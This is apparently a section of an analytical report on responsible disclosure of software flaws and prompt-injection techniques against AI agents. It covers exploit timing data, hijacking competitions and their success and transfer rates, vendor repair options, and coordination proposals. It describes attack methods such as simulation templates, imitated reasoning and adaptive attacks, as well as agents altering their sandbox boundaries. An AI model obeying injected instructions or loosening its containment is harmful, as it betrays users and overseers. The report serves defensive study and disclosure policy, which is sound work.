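The newest figures come mostly from security companies. One of them, VulnCheck, lists flaws that attackers are known to have used, and its *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) covers 884 flaws with first evidence of an attack in 2025. In 29% of cases, the attack happened on or before the day the flaw's CVE was published, up from 23.6% in 2024. Another 9% were attacked within a month of publication and 26% later in the first year. The remaining 36% had been public for more than a year, so publication can still help attackers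 that much later.

Google measures from the release of a patch instead. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, a report from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, estimates the average time to exploitation in 2025 at −7 days, meaning that attacks began a week before the patch. The same average was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The security company Qualys also found an average of −1 day, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Qualys warns attackers exploit flaws before disclosure* (2026).

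The security company Rapid7 (2026) warns that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its confirmed exploitation is shrinking rapidly. Its *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* measures this as the time until the US agency CISA adds the flaw to its list of exploited flaws.

| Source | What it measures | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher and Help Net Security | Mean time from patch to exploitation | −1 day (2024) | −7 days (2025) |
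| VulnCheck and Garrity | Share of exploited flaws attacked on or before CVE day | 29% (2025) | 23.4% (first half of 2026) |
| Garrity | Median time from CVE publication to known exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Rapid7 | Median time to CISA's list | 8.5 days (2024) | 5 days (2025) |

A median of 80 days and a mean of −7 days could both be right, because they start from different events and cover different flaws. A few extreme cases can also shift a mean. If attackers exploit nine flaws 10 days after the patch and a tenth flaw 160 days before it, the mean is −7 days, even though most of the attacks came after the patch.

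None of these figures measures the effect of publication. Publication can't have caused an attack that came before it, and the attack may even be the reason for the publication. VulnCheck notes that companies such as Microsoft and Apple often announce a flaw and report that attackers are using it at the same time. The CVE date is also an imperfect starting point. Garrity, a VulnCheck researcher, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) that the reality is more complex than that date suggests.

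The percentages in the table cover only exploited flaws, and most published flaws are never exploited. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added only 1.4 flaws to its list of exploited flaws for every 100 new CVEs, down from 2.7 in late 2023. About 200 flaws were attacked within 31 days of publication, almost the same as in 2024 and 2025, even though many more flaws were published. Garrity warns that evidence of exploitation often takes a long time to surface, so the recent numbers will probably grow.

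Rapid7, which counts only newly disclosed flaws with high severity scores, found that attackers exploited 146 of them in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. The danger could be rising for serious flaws while staying level for flaws in general. For someone who finds a serious flaw, Rapid7's count is more relevant than the 1.4%.

### Exploits written by AI

Anyone who compares the old and patched versions of a program can see which part was faulty. Researchers had shown by 2008 that software could generate some exploits from patches automatically (paper cited in Bilge and Dumitras). Language models have made this much easier. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Mythos went from a CVE to a working exploit within hours in controlled tests, without human help.

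Such tests show that AI can write exploits quickly, but not how often attackers use it to do so. VulnCheck counted more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 flaws with CVE numbers from 2025, according to a press release on Business Wire. Much of the increase from the previous year was AI-generated demonstration code, some of which was misleading or didn't work. Only about 420 flaws with 2025 numbers were on VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws. Some of those may not have had public exploit code, so attackers are known to have used at most about 4% of the flaws that did.

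Attackers don't always need published exploit code. About a third of the 2025 flaws that ransomware gangs used still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. The gangs must have had their own exploits for these flaws, so withholding a demonstration would have done little to stop them.

Attacks can spread very quickly when a flaw is easy to exploit. The security company Darktrace saw automated attacks on a flaw called React2Shell within days of its disclosure. Attackers broke into one vulnerable cloud server less than two minutes after it went online. Darktrace found only one sample of AI-written malware among these attacks, and ordinary scanning software can find a new server just as fast without AI.

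Until the middle of 2026, there was little sign that AI had changed the overall number of attacks. Kutscher didn't think AI had directly caused the breaches of 2025. Garrity looked at 1,061 flaws found with AI's help and could confirm attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws. He called the impact of AI "real but modest" and thought giving defenders access to better models was more likely to help defenders than attackers.

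More recent evidence is less reassuring. On 3 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents in the coming months. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that companies were finding and fixing far more flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

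*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let AI agents carry out much of a break-in. Developers built these frameworks to test an organisation's own defences, but attackers combine them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run, but they generate a lot of conspicuous activity, so defenders can detect them easily for now. The most widely used framework, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that security companies are tracking the same trend.

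The NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Its examples include a forgotten access key and an unprotected connection between two programs. An attacker can find those without reading security research, so the rise in attacks doesn't show that disclosure has become more dangerous. But an agent that can try a familiar method on thousands of organisations with little effort can do the same with a newly published one. Publishing a flaw that most users can't yet patch is therefore likely to do more harm than it did when each attack took up a person's time.

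### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Keeping a flaw secret protects users only until attackers find it themselves. Before 2017, estimates of how long that usually takes were largely guesswork. That year, researchers published two estimates that differ by a factor of about three.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of secret software flaws within a year. They analysed a collection of more than 200 such flaws, to which the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, had rare access (*Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities*, 2017). In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put the figure at 15 to 20%, using records of more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software such as web browsers and Android.

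The two groups studied different kinds of flaws. Ablon and Bogart's flaws came from professional exploit writers, who wanted their exploits to keep working and so had good reason to hold on to flaws that others were unlikely to find. Herr and colleagues used flaws reported to vendors, in popular programs that many researchers were searching at the same time, often with similar tools.

The groups also detected rediscoveries differently. Ablon and Bogart could detect one only if somebody made the flaw public, so they would have missed a second attacker who kept quiet. Herr and colleagues relied on vendors' incomplete records of duplicate reports. Both estimates could therefore be too low. Neither estimate directly measures how often criminals find a flaw that an honest researcher has already reported, which is what a finder most wants to know.

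Even the higher estimate implies that most embargoes used to hold. If people rediscover 20% of flaws in a year at a steady pace, they rediscover about 5% in 90 days. At 5.7% a year, they rediscover between 1% and 2% in that time. The worked example in the discussion of deadlines assumed 45% in 90 days. With the 2017 rates, the expected damage from keeping a flaw secret until a patch on day 90 falls from 20.3 units to 2.4 at the higher rate or 0.6 at the lower. Publishing on day 45 without a patch would still cause about 45 units of damage if the vendor took until day 90. On these numbers, rediscovery alone was never a strong reason for short deadlines, which were useful mainly because they put pressure on vendors.

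A high rate would weaken the case for secrecy considerably. If attackers probably know about a flaw already, publishing it tells them little, while users learn that they should apply a workaround or check for signs of a break-in. But publication can still do harm, because one group of attackers may know about a flaw while thousands of others don't, and Bilge and Dumitras's data suggest that this makes a large difference to the number of victims.

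Anthropic thinks that AI is raising this rate, but AI could also lower it. If a program contains a very large number of flaws, two people using AI could each find hundreds without much overlap. Martin reported that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand flaws in one month.

Researchers were already arguing twenty years ago about how many undiscovered flaws software contains. When fewer flaws remain, attackers are more likely to find one that has been kept secret, and fixing it does more good because they have fewer others to find. Eric Rescorla, whom Arora and colleagues cite, argued in 2004 that finding flaws hardly improves software and that disclosing them isn't worthwhile. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter later found evidence that finding flaws does improve security.

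No one has yet published how often attackers exploit flaws found with AI. Garrity counted 126 published CVEs among the 23,019 findings that Anthropic had announced, and could confirm attacks on only one. This might mean that attackers rarely find the same flaws, but most of the findings aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone is exploiting them.

Without a reliable average, a finder can still consider how they found the flaw. If a publicly available model found it after a simple request, other people may well know about it already. If it took a specialist months of work, an embargo is more likely to keep the flaw secret, at least until models can do the same work.

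## Can an AI company patch a hijacking weakness?

An embargo protects users mainly by giving the company time to fix the weakness. A company can usually block a particular hijacking attack quickly and, over several months, make the technique behind it less successful. No company has shown that its model resists every attempt. How much users gain from an embargo therefore depends on which part of the product the company repairs.

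The table compares five kinds of repair. The times are rough estimates based on the work each repair involves, though EchoLeak and the dates of recent model releases partly support the longer ones.

| Repair | Likely time | What can still work afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Block one payload | Hours to days | The same technique in other words |
| Retrain a filter | Days to weeks | Wordings unlike the filter's training examples |
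| Change the product's permissions or data flow | Days to months | Misuse of the permissions that remain |
| Train the model further | Weeks to months | Techniques that the training didn't cover |
| Replace the model with a successor | Months | Techniques that also work on the successor |

### Blocking a payload or retraining a filter

A company that runs an agent on its own servers could block the exact text of a reported attack the day it receives the report, but the attacker would then only have to change the wording. The simulation template from Gray Swan's competition worked in 21 scenarios, each with its own harmful action, so at least the part that named the action had to change each time. A rule against the text from one scenario would have missed the versions for the other 20. A rule broad enough to catch them all, such as one rejecting any email that describes a simulation, would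 also block a lot of ordinary mail between engineers.

A filter can do better. This is a separate and usually smaller model that judges whether text looks like an attack before the agent acts on it. Engineers write many variations on the reported payload, add harmless texts that resemble them, and retrain the filter to tell the two apart. It should then catch some unreported paraphrases, as long as they are similar enough to the examples.

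Hostile messages are rare, so a filter with even a low rate of false alarms can stop more legitimate messages than attacks. Suppose an assistant reads a million messages a day, 100 of them hostile. A filter that catches 99% of the hostile messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would stop 99 attacks and about 1,000 legitimate messages. The company can quickly make the filter stricter after an alarming report, but its customers will then lose more legitimate messages. Anthropic has faced the same trade-off with jailbreaks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the document on safety tests published with the model, explains that the company chose a temporarily wider safety margin while it worked on reducing false alarms.

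### How Microsoft closed EchoLeak

A weakness called EchoLeak could take data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without any action by the user (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Researchers at Aim Security reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed the weakness on its own servers in May, and it became public in June.

A 90-day deadline would have expired by 1 May at the latest, probably before the fix was complete. Extending a link filter and shortening a list of approved addresses doesn't sound like four months' work, so the coding probably wasn't the slow part. A company also has to work out why its safeguards failed, look for other ways around them and check that the repair doesn't break normal use. Even a product-level flaw can therefore take longer to fix than the usual embargo allows.

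Once Microsoft had made the change, though, every customer had it, so the 30 extra days that Project Zero used to give users to install a fix would have served no purpose. Attackers also had no patch to compare with the old version to find the flaw. When an agent runs on the vendor's servers, a finder can reasonably publish a product-level flaw soon after the fix.

This advantage disappears when people run the model themselves. Several of the models in Gray Swan's competition, including DeepSeek's and Alibaba's, have weights that anyone can download. Their makers can release a better version but can't change the copies that people already have.

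### Training the model or replacing it

Further training of the current model or its successor is the only repair that changes the model's tendency to obey instructions in data. Developers typically give the model many tasks with planted instructions and reward it for continuing with the user's request. Meta trained SecAlign-70B specifically to resist prompt injection, but participants in the competition still hijacked it.

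Training can also make a model ignore instructions it should follow. A user may ask an assistant to do whatever a manager's email says, and a model trained to ignore every instruction in an email couldn't do that. The company has to test the retrained model on ordinary work as well as on attacks, which is part of why retraining takes longer than changing a filter.

Companies have found faster ways to produce the attacks they need for training. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack OpenAI's other models, so that the company could find and fix weaknesses before wider release. The attacking model learns through self-play, practising against models that are themselves learning to resist. OpenAI considered its earlier testing methods a bottleneck, and its latest models had already reached the top of the commonly used tests. With a tool like this, a company could probably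 turn one reported technique into a large set of training examples within days, but it would still have to train and test the model.

Someone who reports a hijacking technique and waits 90 days to publish it will often see the company release a new model in that time. VentureBeat dates the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 to 5 February 2026, and Anthropic published the one for Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 came in between, so Anthropic released at least three successors in under eight months, or one every 11 weeks on average. But a new model may not have learned to resist the technique if the report arrived late in its training, and customers may keep using the old model because they have built their software around it.

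A company can change its system prompt, the standing instructions that a product gives to its model. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had some child-safety problems. Anthropic dealt with most of them by changing the system prompt on its own claude.ai site and left changes in training for future releases. A customer who used the model through other software wouldn't have received the new system prompt.

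The same model can also be part of more than one product. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). A better filter in one would not protect the other, but retraining the shared model could help both.

### What 272,000 attempts showed

Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena competition tested models without their filters. The organisers asked vendors that run filters by default to switch them off. The results, published in March 2026, therefore show how well the models themselves resisted hijacking, not how secure the finished products were.

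Participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, and at least once against every model. Dziemian and colleagues report success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, participants hijacked Opus 4.5 in 13 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them. Attempts succeeded more often against agents that used tools such as email (4.8%) than against coding agents (2.5%).

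A rate of 0.5% measures how often attackers succeed while they are still searching for an attack that works. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally succeeded against, at least half worked again. Someone who copies a working payload from a publication would therefore have far better odds than the competition's overall success rates.

For every model, successes rose roughly in step with attempts. If each model had only a few weaknesses, successes should have become rarer as participants used them up, but they didn't. That doesn't prove the supply of techniques is endless, because participants could keep adapting a template that already worked, and each new version could count as another success. For several models, successes suddenly began to come faster, and Dziemian and colleagues think this may be because participants had found an effective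 method and reused it.

Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound, since participants knew more than a real attacker would. But the competition allowed only attacks completed in one turn, so the bound doesn't cover an attacker who sends several messages and adjusts each one to the agent's earlier responses.

An earlier competition suggests that models had already improved. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month of attacks on 22 models in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts and again broke every model. Attacks hidden in outside data succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. In the later Arena, even Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in only about 16% of attempts, counting those that failed because its reply revealed the attack.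 The two competitions used different scenarios, so they can't show exactly how much models improved.

### Attackers who adapt

A defence can look strong because its designers tested it only on old attacks. An adaptive attacker finds out how the defence works, tries an attack, sees what the agent does and revises the attack until it succeeds. Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested defences with adaptive attacks in their 2025 paper *The Attacker Moves Second*. Dziemian and colleagues cite it as evidence that such attacks can easily get past defences previously reported to stop every attack.

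If a vendor retrains a filter on a reported payload and then tests it on the same payload, the filter will almost certainly pass. The vendor learns much more by asking people who know what has changed to try to get around the new filter. CAISI draws a similar lesson from the Arena, arguing that security tests have to keep changing because real attackers tailor their techniques to particular targets and defences.

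It is also hard to stop attackers from practising. A company can limit how often someone can attempt an attack or close suspicious accounts, but a person preparing a hijacking can buy access to the same product, experiment on their own inbox, and send the victim only the version that worked.

Making more attempts also helps the attacker. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks. Attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with 100.

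If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be

$$1-(1-0.047)^n,$$

which is about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The measured figures are lower, presumably because the model resists reliably in some scenarios and poorly in others. Persistence doesn't guarantee success, then, but a rate measured on one attempt still greatly understates what a patient attacker can do.

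### How far newer models have improved

Newer models are clearly harder to hijack. The best evidence comes from tests that used the same kind of attack on old and new models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* compares Claude Opus 5 with Opus 4.8, and Digital Applied (2026) compares Claude Fable 5 with Opus 4.8. The table also includes results for Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol.

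| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacker's success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
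| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | – | 0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test of indirect injection | – | 2.87% | Cross |

Opus 5 reduced the attack success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark by almost two-thirds, and Fable 5 reduced the rate for coding attacks by about four-fifths. Other comparisons in the table are less meaningful. For example, Opus 4.6 has a better coding result than the newer Opus 4.8, but the tests may well have become harder between the two releases.

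Opus 4.6's resistance to hijacking depended heavily on the setting. Attackers never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, but with 200 attempts they usually succeeded when the agent operated a graphical interface. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered their success rate there from 78.6% to 57.1%, a useful reduction but far from a fix. A vendor that reports near-perfect resistance in one setting may still have a serious problem in another.

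The improvement has continued since Opus 5. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test it reported. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, has improved too, according to *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026). This matters because companies use small models for quick, repetitive jobs such as sorting email from strangers.

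OpenAI's models are still more vulnerable to instructions in outside material than to attacks typed by the user. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but only 97.13% of indirect ones. At that rate, about 29 of every 1,000 similar indirect attacks would succeed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the same pattern for an earlier model.

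Attackers can also still find tasks on which the best models fail. PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, built a benchmark from long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. Its *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in showing that agents are vulnerable, but AI companies have an equally obvious interest in showing the opposite. Their tests also cover different work. Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat their competition every quarter with new scenarios and models, which should make progress easier to track than comparing different companies' tests.

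### Is a complete solution possible?

Many of the people responsible for defending agents doubt that an AI company can patch a hijacking weakness. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's article on Opus 5. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had reached much the same view. In June 2026 Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor who works for Pillar Security, called prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem for essentially the same reason as David C (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

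Anthropic is more optimistic about what a company can achieve in practice. Boris Cherny, who works there on the coding agent Claude Code, said three defences together bring the success rate of attacks down to about zero. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes the list: Opus 5's training, probes that look for signs of prompt injection, and Claude Code's Auto Mode. An attacker would have to get the same text past all three.

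Programmers can check a fix for SQL injection by reading the code, but a company can only check a fix to a language model by testing many attacks and counting how many succeed. Opus 5 may resist every attack in a test and have no internal barrier that guarantees it will resist the next one.

The browser test recorded no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of everything attackers might do, this result would rule out a true success rate above roughly 2.3% with 95% confidence. Real attackers don't choose at random, so the true rate may be higher. The result is still very good news for users, since an attack that used to work in one case out of 20 and now almost never works is much less attractive to criminals.

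Someone who reports a technique should therefore interpret "fixed" more narrowly than they would for ordinary software. The vendor can rerun the reported attacks, have skilled testers adapt them, and say how often they still succeed, but it can't honestly promise that no variation will work.

### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

The usual response to this uncertainty is to assume that some hijackings will succeed and to limit the harm they can do. An agent is especially dangerous if it has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", meaning that it can read private data, reads material from strangers and can send information out. If it can't send information out, for example, a hijacker can't easily extract the private data. Fogel also cited Meta's "Rule of Two", under which an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session unless a person has to approve its actions.

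Fogel considers both rules helpful but incomplete, because researchers have already demonstrated attacks that need only two of the properties. In the email from the Arena, for example, the attacker wanted the assistant to hide a deadline. That required access to the inbox and a message from a stranger, but nothing had to leave the user's account. A company that followed the trifecta strictly could still leave its customers open to this attack.

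Dziemian and colleagues recommend a stronger kind of separation, in which untrusted text can't determine what the agent does next. In the email case, it could work as follows:

1. The user asks for a summary of urgent mail.
2. Before anything opens the inbox, the system turns this request into a fixed plan: fetch the messages, summarise them and show the summary.
3. A model without access to any tools reads the messages and writes the summary.
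4. Ordinary software carries out the plan and refuses any action that isn't in it.

However the attacker words the email, it can no longer make the assistant mark a message as read, because the plan doesn't include that step. But the email might still cause the model to leave the deadline out of its summary, which would do much of the same harm. The system would also be less useful for open-ended requests. If the user asks the assistant to read a message and deal with whatever it raises, nobody can write the whole plan in advance.

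Simpler restrictions can fail in less obvious ways. Fogel described cases in which lists of approved commands made attacks easier because they already included the commands the hijacked agent needed. In others, the agent's output changed the boundaries of the sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. A restriction works only if software outside the model enforces it and the agent cannot alter it. Because agents act quickly, Fogel also wants monitoring that can stop them automatically, and short-lived credentials that limit how long a hijacker can use the agent's access.

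These measures don't fix the model's weakness, but a business can take many of them without the model's maker. It can disconnect its assistant from outside mail, require approval before a payment, or give the agent an account with fewer permissions. If the product has the right settings, the business can make these changes within a day, while the maker needs weeks or months to retrain the model. But to choose the right restriction, the business has to know roughly what kind of attack it faces.

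## Who should be told first when one technique works on many models?

Each AI company can fix only its own models and products. A technique that hijacks one company's agent may also work on agents from several others, and those companies won't know about it unless the finder or the first company tells them.

### How often attacks transfer

An attack transfers when it was written for one model but also works on another. Dziemian and colleagues measured transfer after the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the competition in which participants hijacked all 13 models. They selected 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, and reran them on the same 13 models and two others. Four of the models can't process images, so they were tested on only 2,449 of the attacks.

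Attacks that had beaten strong models usually worked on weaker ones, but attacks on weak models rarely worked on strong ones.

| Where participants had found the attacks | Share that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 | Share that worked on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% when repeated | 44–81% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | More than 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

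The selection contained only 44 attacks on Opus 4.5, so the percentages in the first row are rough. In the rerun, 2.5% of all the attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5, including the ones originally used on it. Without those, the rate was below 2%. More than half of the attacks succeeded against Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack that overcomes strong safety training exploits something basic in how models follow instructions. The competition's design could also have produced part of the pattern. Participants could switch between models, so some may have perfected an attack on weaker models before trying it on Opus 4.5. If it succeeded there, it would work on both, whatever the reason. Under either explanation, a finder who has beaten one of the strongest models should probably expect most others to be vulnerable.

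The simulation template that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models was the largest of five families of nearly identical attacks. The other four covered between three and eight scenarios and between five and nine models. Each of the four families covering the most scenarios came from a single participant, but the fifth came from nine people, who may all have known the same older technique. If nine people in one competition can arrive at nearly the same text, an embargo on that text wouldn't keep it secret for long.

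Some techniques are tied more closely to one company's models. The most successful technique in the competition imitated a model's private reasoning. It worked 27% of the time in the transfer test, slightly less often than the three leading techniques in that test, possibly because companies format that reasoning differently. Transfer also declines as companies improve their models. In Google's case, 45% of the attacks worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

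### Checking which models are vulnerable

A finder can try the attack on other models before deciding whom to tell. If the attack works half the time on a model, five tries have a 97% chance of producing at least one success. If it works 10% of the time, the finder needs 29 tries for a 95% chance, and if it works 2.5% of the time, about 119. These figures assume that the tries are independent. Even if one wording fails on a model, another may still work.

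A few failed attacks don't show that a model is safe, especially if it is one of the more robust ones. Testing also sends the attack to the servers of companies that don't yet know what it is. A finder who can't test widely could first tell the makers of models at least as weak as the one they have beaten, since the transfer results suggest those are the most likely to be vulnerable.

### Why not tell everyone?

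If the finder tells only one company and publishes 90 days later, the other companies learn of the technique on the same day as attackers. The finder can't rely on the first company to warn the others. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness.

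But every additional recipient might leak the technique. Suppose each one independently has a 2% chance of leaking it before the planned publication date. The formula used for repeated attack attempts then gives about a 17% chance of at least one leak for the nine companies whose models were in the Arena, and 64% for 50 recipients.

Telling a company about the technique before publication adds about two percentage points to the risk of an early leak, which at worst exposes everyone. Telling it is therefore worthwhile if this prevents more than about 2% of the harm that publication would otherwise cause. The share prevented is $rs$, where $s$ is the share of all vulnerable users that the company serves and $r$ is the share of the harm to them that it can prevent with advance notice. For example, a company that can prevent half of the harm to its users needs to serve more than about 4% of all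 vulnerable users.

Nobody knows the chance of a leak, and it surely varies between a small security team and a large company that sends the report to several departments. Still, the calculation suggests that a finder should tell the major model makers privately, but not thousands of small businesses that use their models.

Some open-source maintainers doubt that embargoes still keep much secret. On a security mailing list in 2026, Jeremy Stanley described being tempted to treat any flaw found with a language model as trivial for others to find, and to stop embargoing such flaws. Coopersmith (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of internet name servers seemed to agree. If a given technique is that easy to find, a leak does less additional harm, and the finder should be more willing to tell many companies at once.

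### When several companies share a flaw

Arora, Telang and Xu's formula for disclosure deadlines covers only one vendor, but adding up the losses of each vendor's users extends it to several. When a flaw affects several vendors, they may have to decide whether to release their fixes together, since one vendor's fix can reveal the flaw in another's product.

In the earlier example, attackers were equally likely to find a flaw on any of the first 200 days, and each day of exposure did one unit of damage to users. Suppose two companies with equal numbers of users share the flaw. Company A needs 30 days to fix it and company B needs 80. The table shows the expected damage to each company's users.

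| Arrangement | A's users | B's users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company releases its fix when ready, and A's fix reveals the flaw | 2.3 | 52.3 | 54.5 |
| Both companies wait until day 80 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Each company releases its fix when ready, and A's fix reveals nothing | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.3 |

Waiting is better overall than releasing a fix early that reveals the technique, but it leaves A's users exposed in the meantime. A therefore has a reason to break the agreement, particularly if its customers would blame it for an attack it could have prevented.

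Companies that run agents on their own servers can often achieve the result in the last row because, as with Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak, attackers don't receive a patch to compare with the old version. These companies need to agree on when anyone will publish the technique, but each can repair its own product as soon as its fix is ready. This still depends on A being discreet, because a detailed announcement to its customers could reveal as much as a patch.

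A group of companies is also less likely than a single company to meet a deadline. Within 90 days, vendors fixed about 85% of the flaws that Project Zero reported to them. If nine companies each had an 85% chance of meeting a deadline, independently of the others, all nine would meet it about 23% of the time. Waiting for all of them would let the slowest company delay publication indefinitely. A fixed publication date avoids that, although some users will probably be unprotected when it arrives.

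### Warning some users early

An early warning could help a business restrict its agent before the model's developer has a fix. But sharing the technique itself is risky, and few businesses have enough users to justify that risk.

Businesses may need only a workaround, such as advice to limit what an assistant can do while it reads mail from strangers. Suppose each warning had a 2% chance of leaking to an attacker, who would then have a 1% chance of working out the technique from the advice. Each warning would add only a 0.02% risk of exposing the technique, so it would make sense to warn much smaller businesses too.

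Persuading businesses to act is difficult. Few will restrict a useful assistant because of a vague warning, and a more detailed warning gives attackers more to work with. The model's maker could help by confirming that the threat is real, or by changing the risky permission for every customer.

Early warnings also favour businesses that the vendor or finder happens to know. If one of them leaks the technique, the businesses that weren't warned suffer most. When a precaution reveals little about the attack, the finder may do better to publish the precaution for everyone and keep only the technique private.

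### A centre for flaws that transfer

*In House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors, proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center for AI. Longpre and Appel explain in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many people who find flaws either report nothing or tell one developer and overlook the others. A finder usually can't list every product that contains a given model, because companies often build models into their services without telling the public.

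The process would work as follows:

1. The finder fills in a standard report that identifies the system, describes the flaw, explains how to reproduce it and includes tags that help companies prioritise it. For faulty outputs, the report also gives figures on how often they occur.
2. The centre sends the report to the parties that could help. These might be model developers, the services that host models, app developers and government agencies.
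3. For sensitive flaws, the centre sets a period of secrecy and deals with requests to extend it.
4. The public learns of the flaw when that period ends.

The most useful figures for a hijacking technique would be its success rate on each model and the number of tries. A company could use them to judge whether its own model was likely to be vulnerable before spending time on the report.

A centre could also make leaks more damaging. A finder who tells nine companies about one technique risks exposing that technique, but someone who breaks into the centre might obtain hundreds. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this danger in their 2026 paper on FLARE-AI, a tool for sending one report to many recipients. By default, the tool lets finders create a report without storing it on a server. They can then choose recipients from dozens of developers, security agencies and databases, with suggestions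 from the software.

This design avoids putting every report in one place, but it does only part of the proposed centre's job. After a report reaches nine companies, somebody still has to settle when they will publish it and who decides if one of them asks for more time.

### What exists at the end of 2026

CERT/CC is the closest thing to such a centre. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC staff and a specialist AI team can review a FLARE-AI report, check whether other vendors share the weakness, and arrange disclosure among them. CERT/CC can also issue a CVE.

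FLARE-AI delivered these reports through VINCE, the CERT/CC system that CISA replaced in September 2026, so a finder should confirm that CERT/CC has received the report. Finders may not know about CERT/CC, since Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found that AI researchers were less aware of organisations such as CERT/CC and CISA than software security experts were.

AI companies can also tell each other about attacks directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, want the Forum to reveal how much the companies use this agreement. Without that information, someone who reports an attack to one member can't assume that the others will learn of it.

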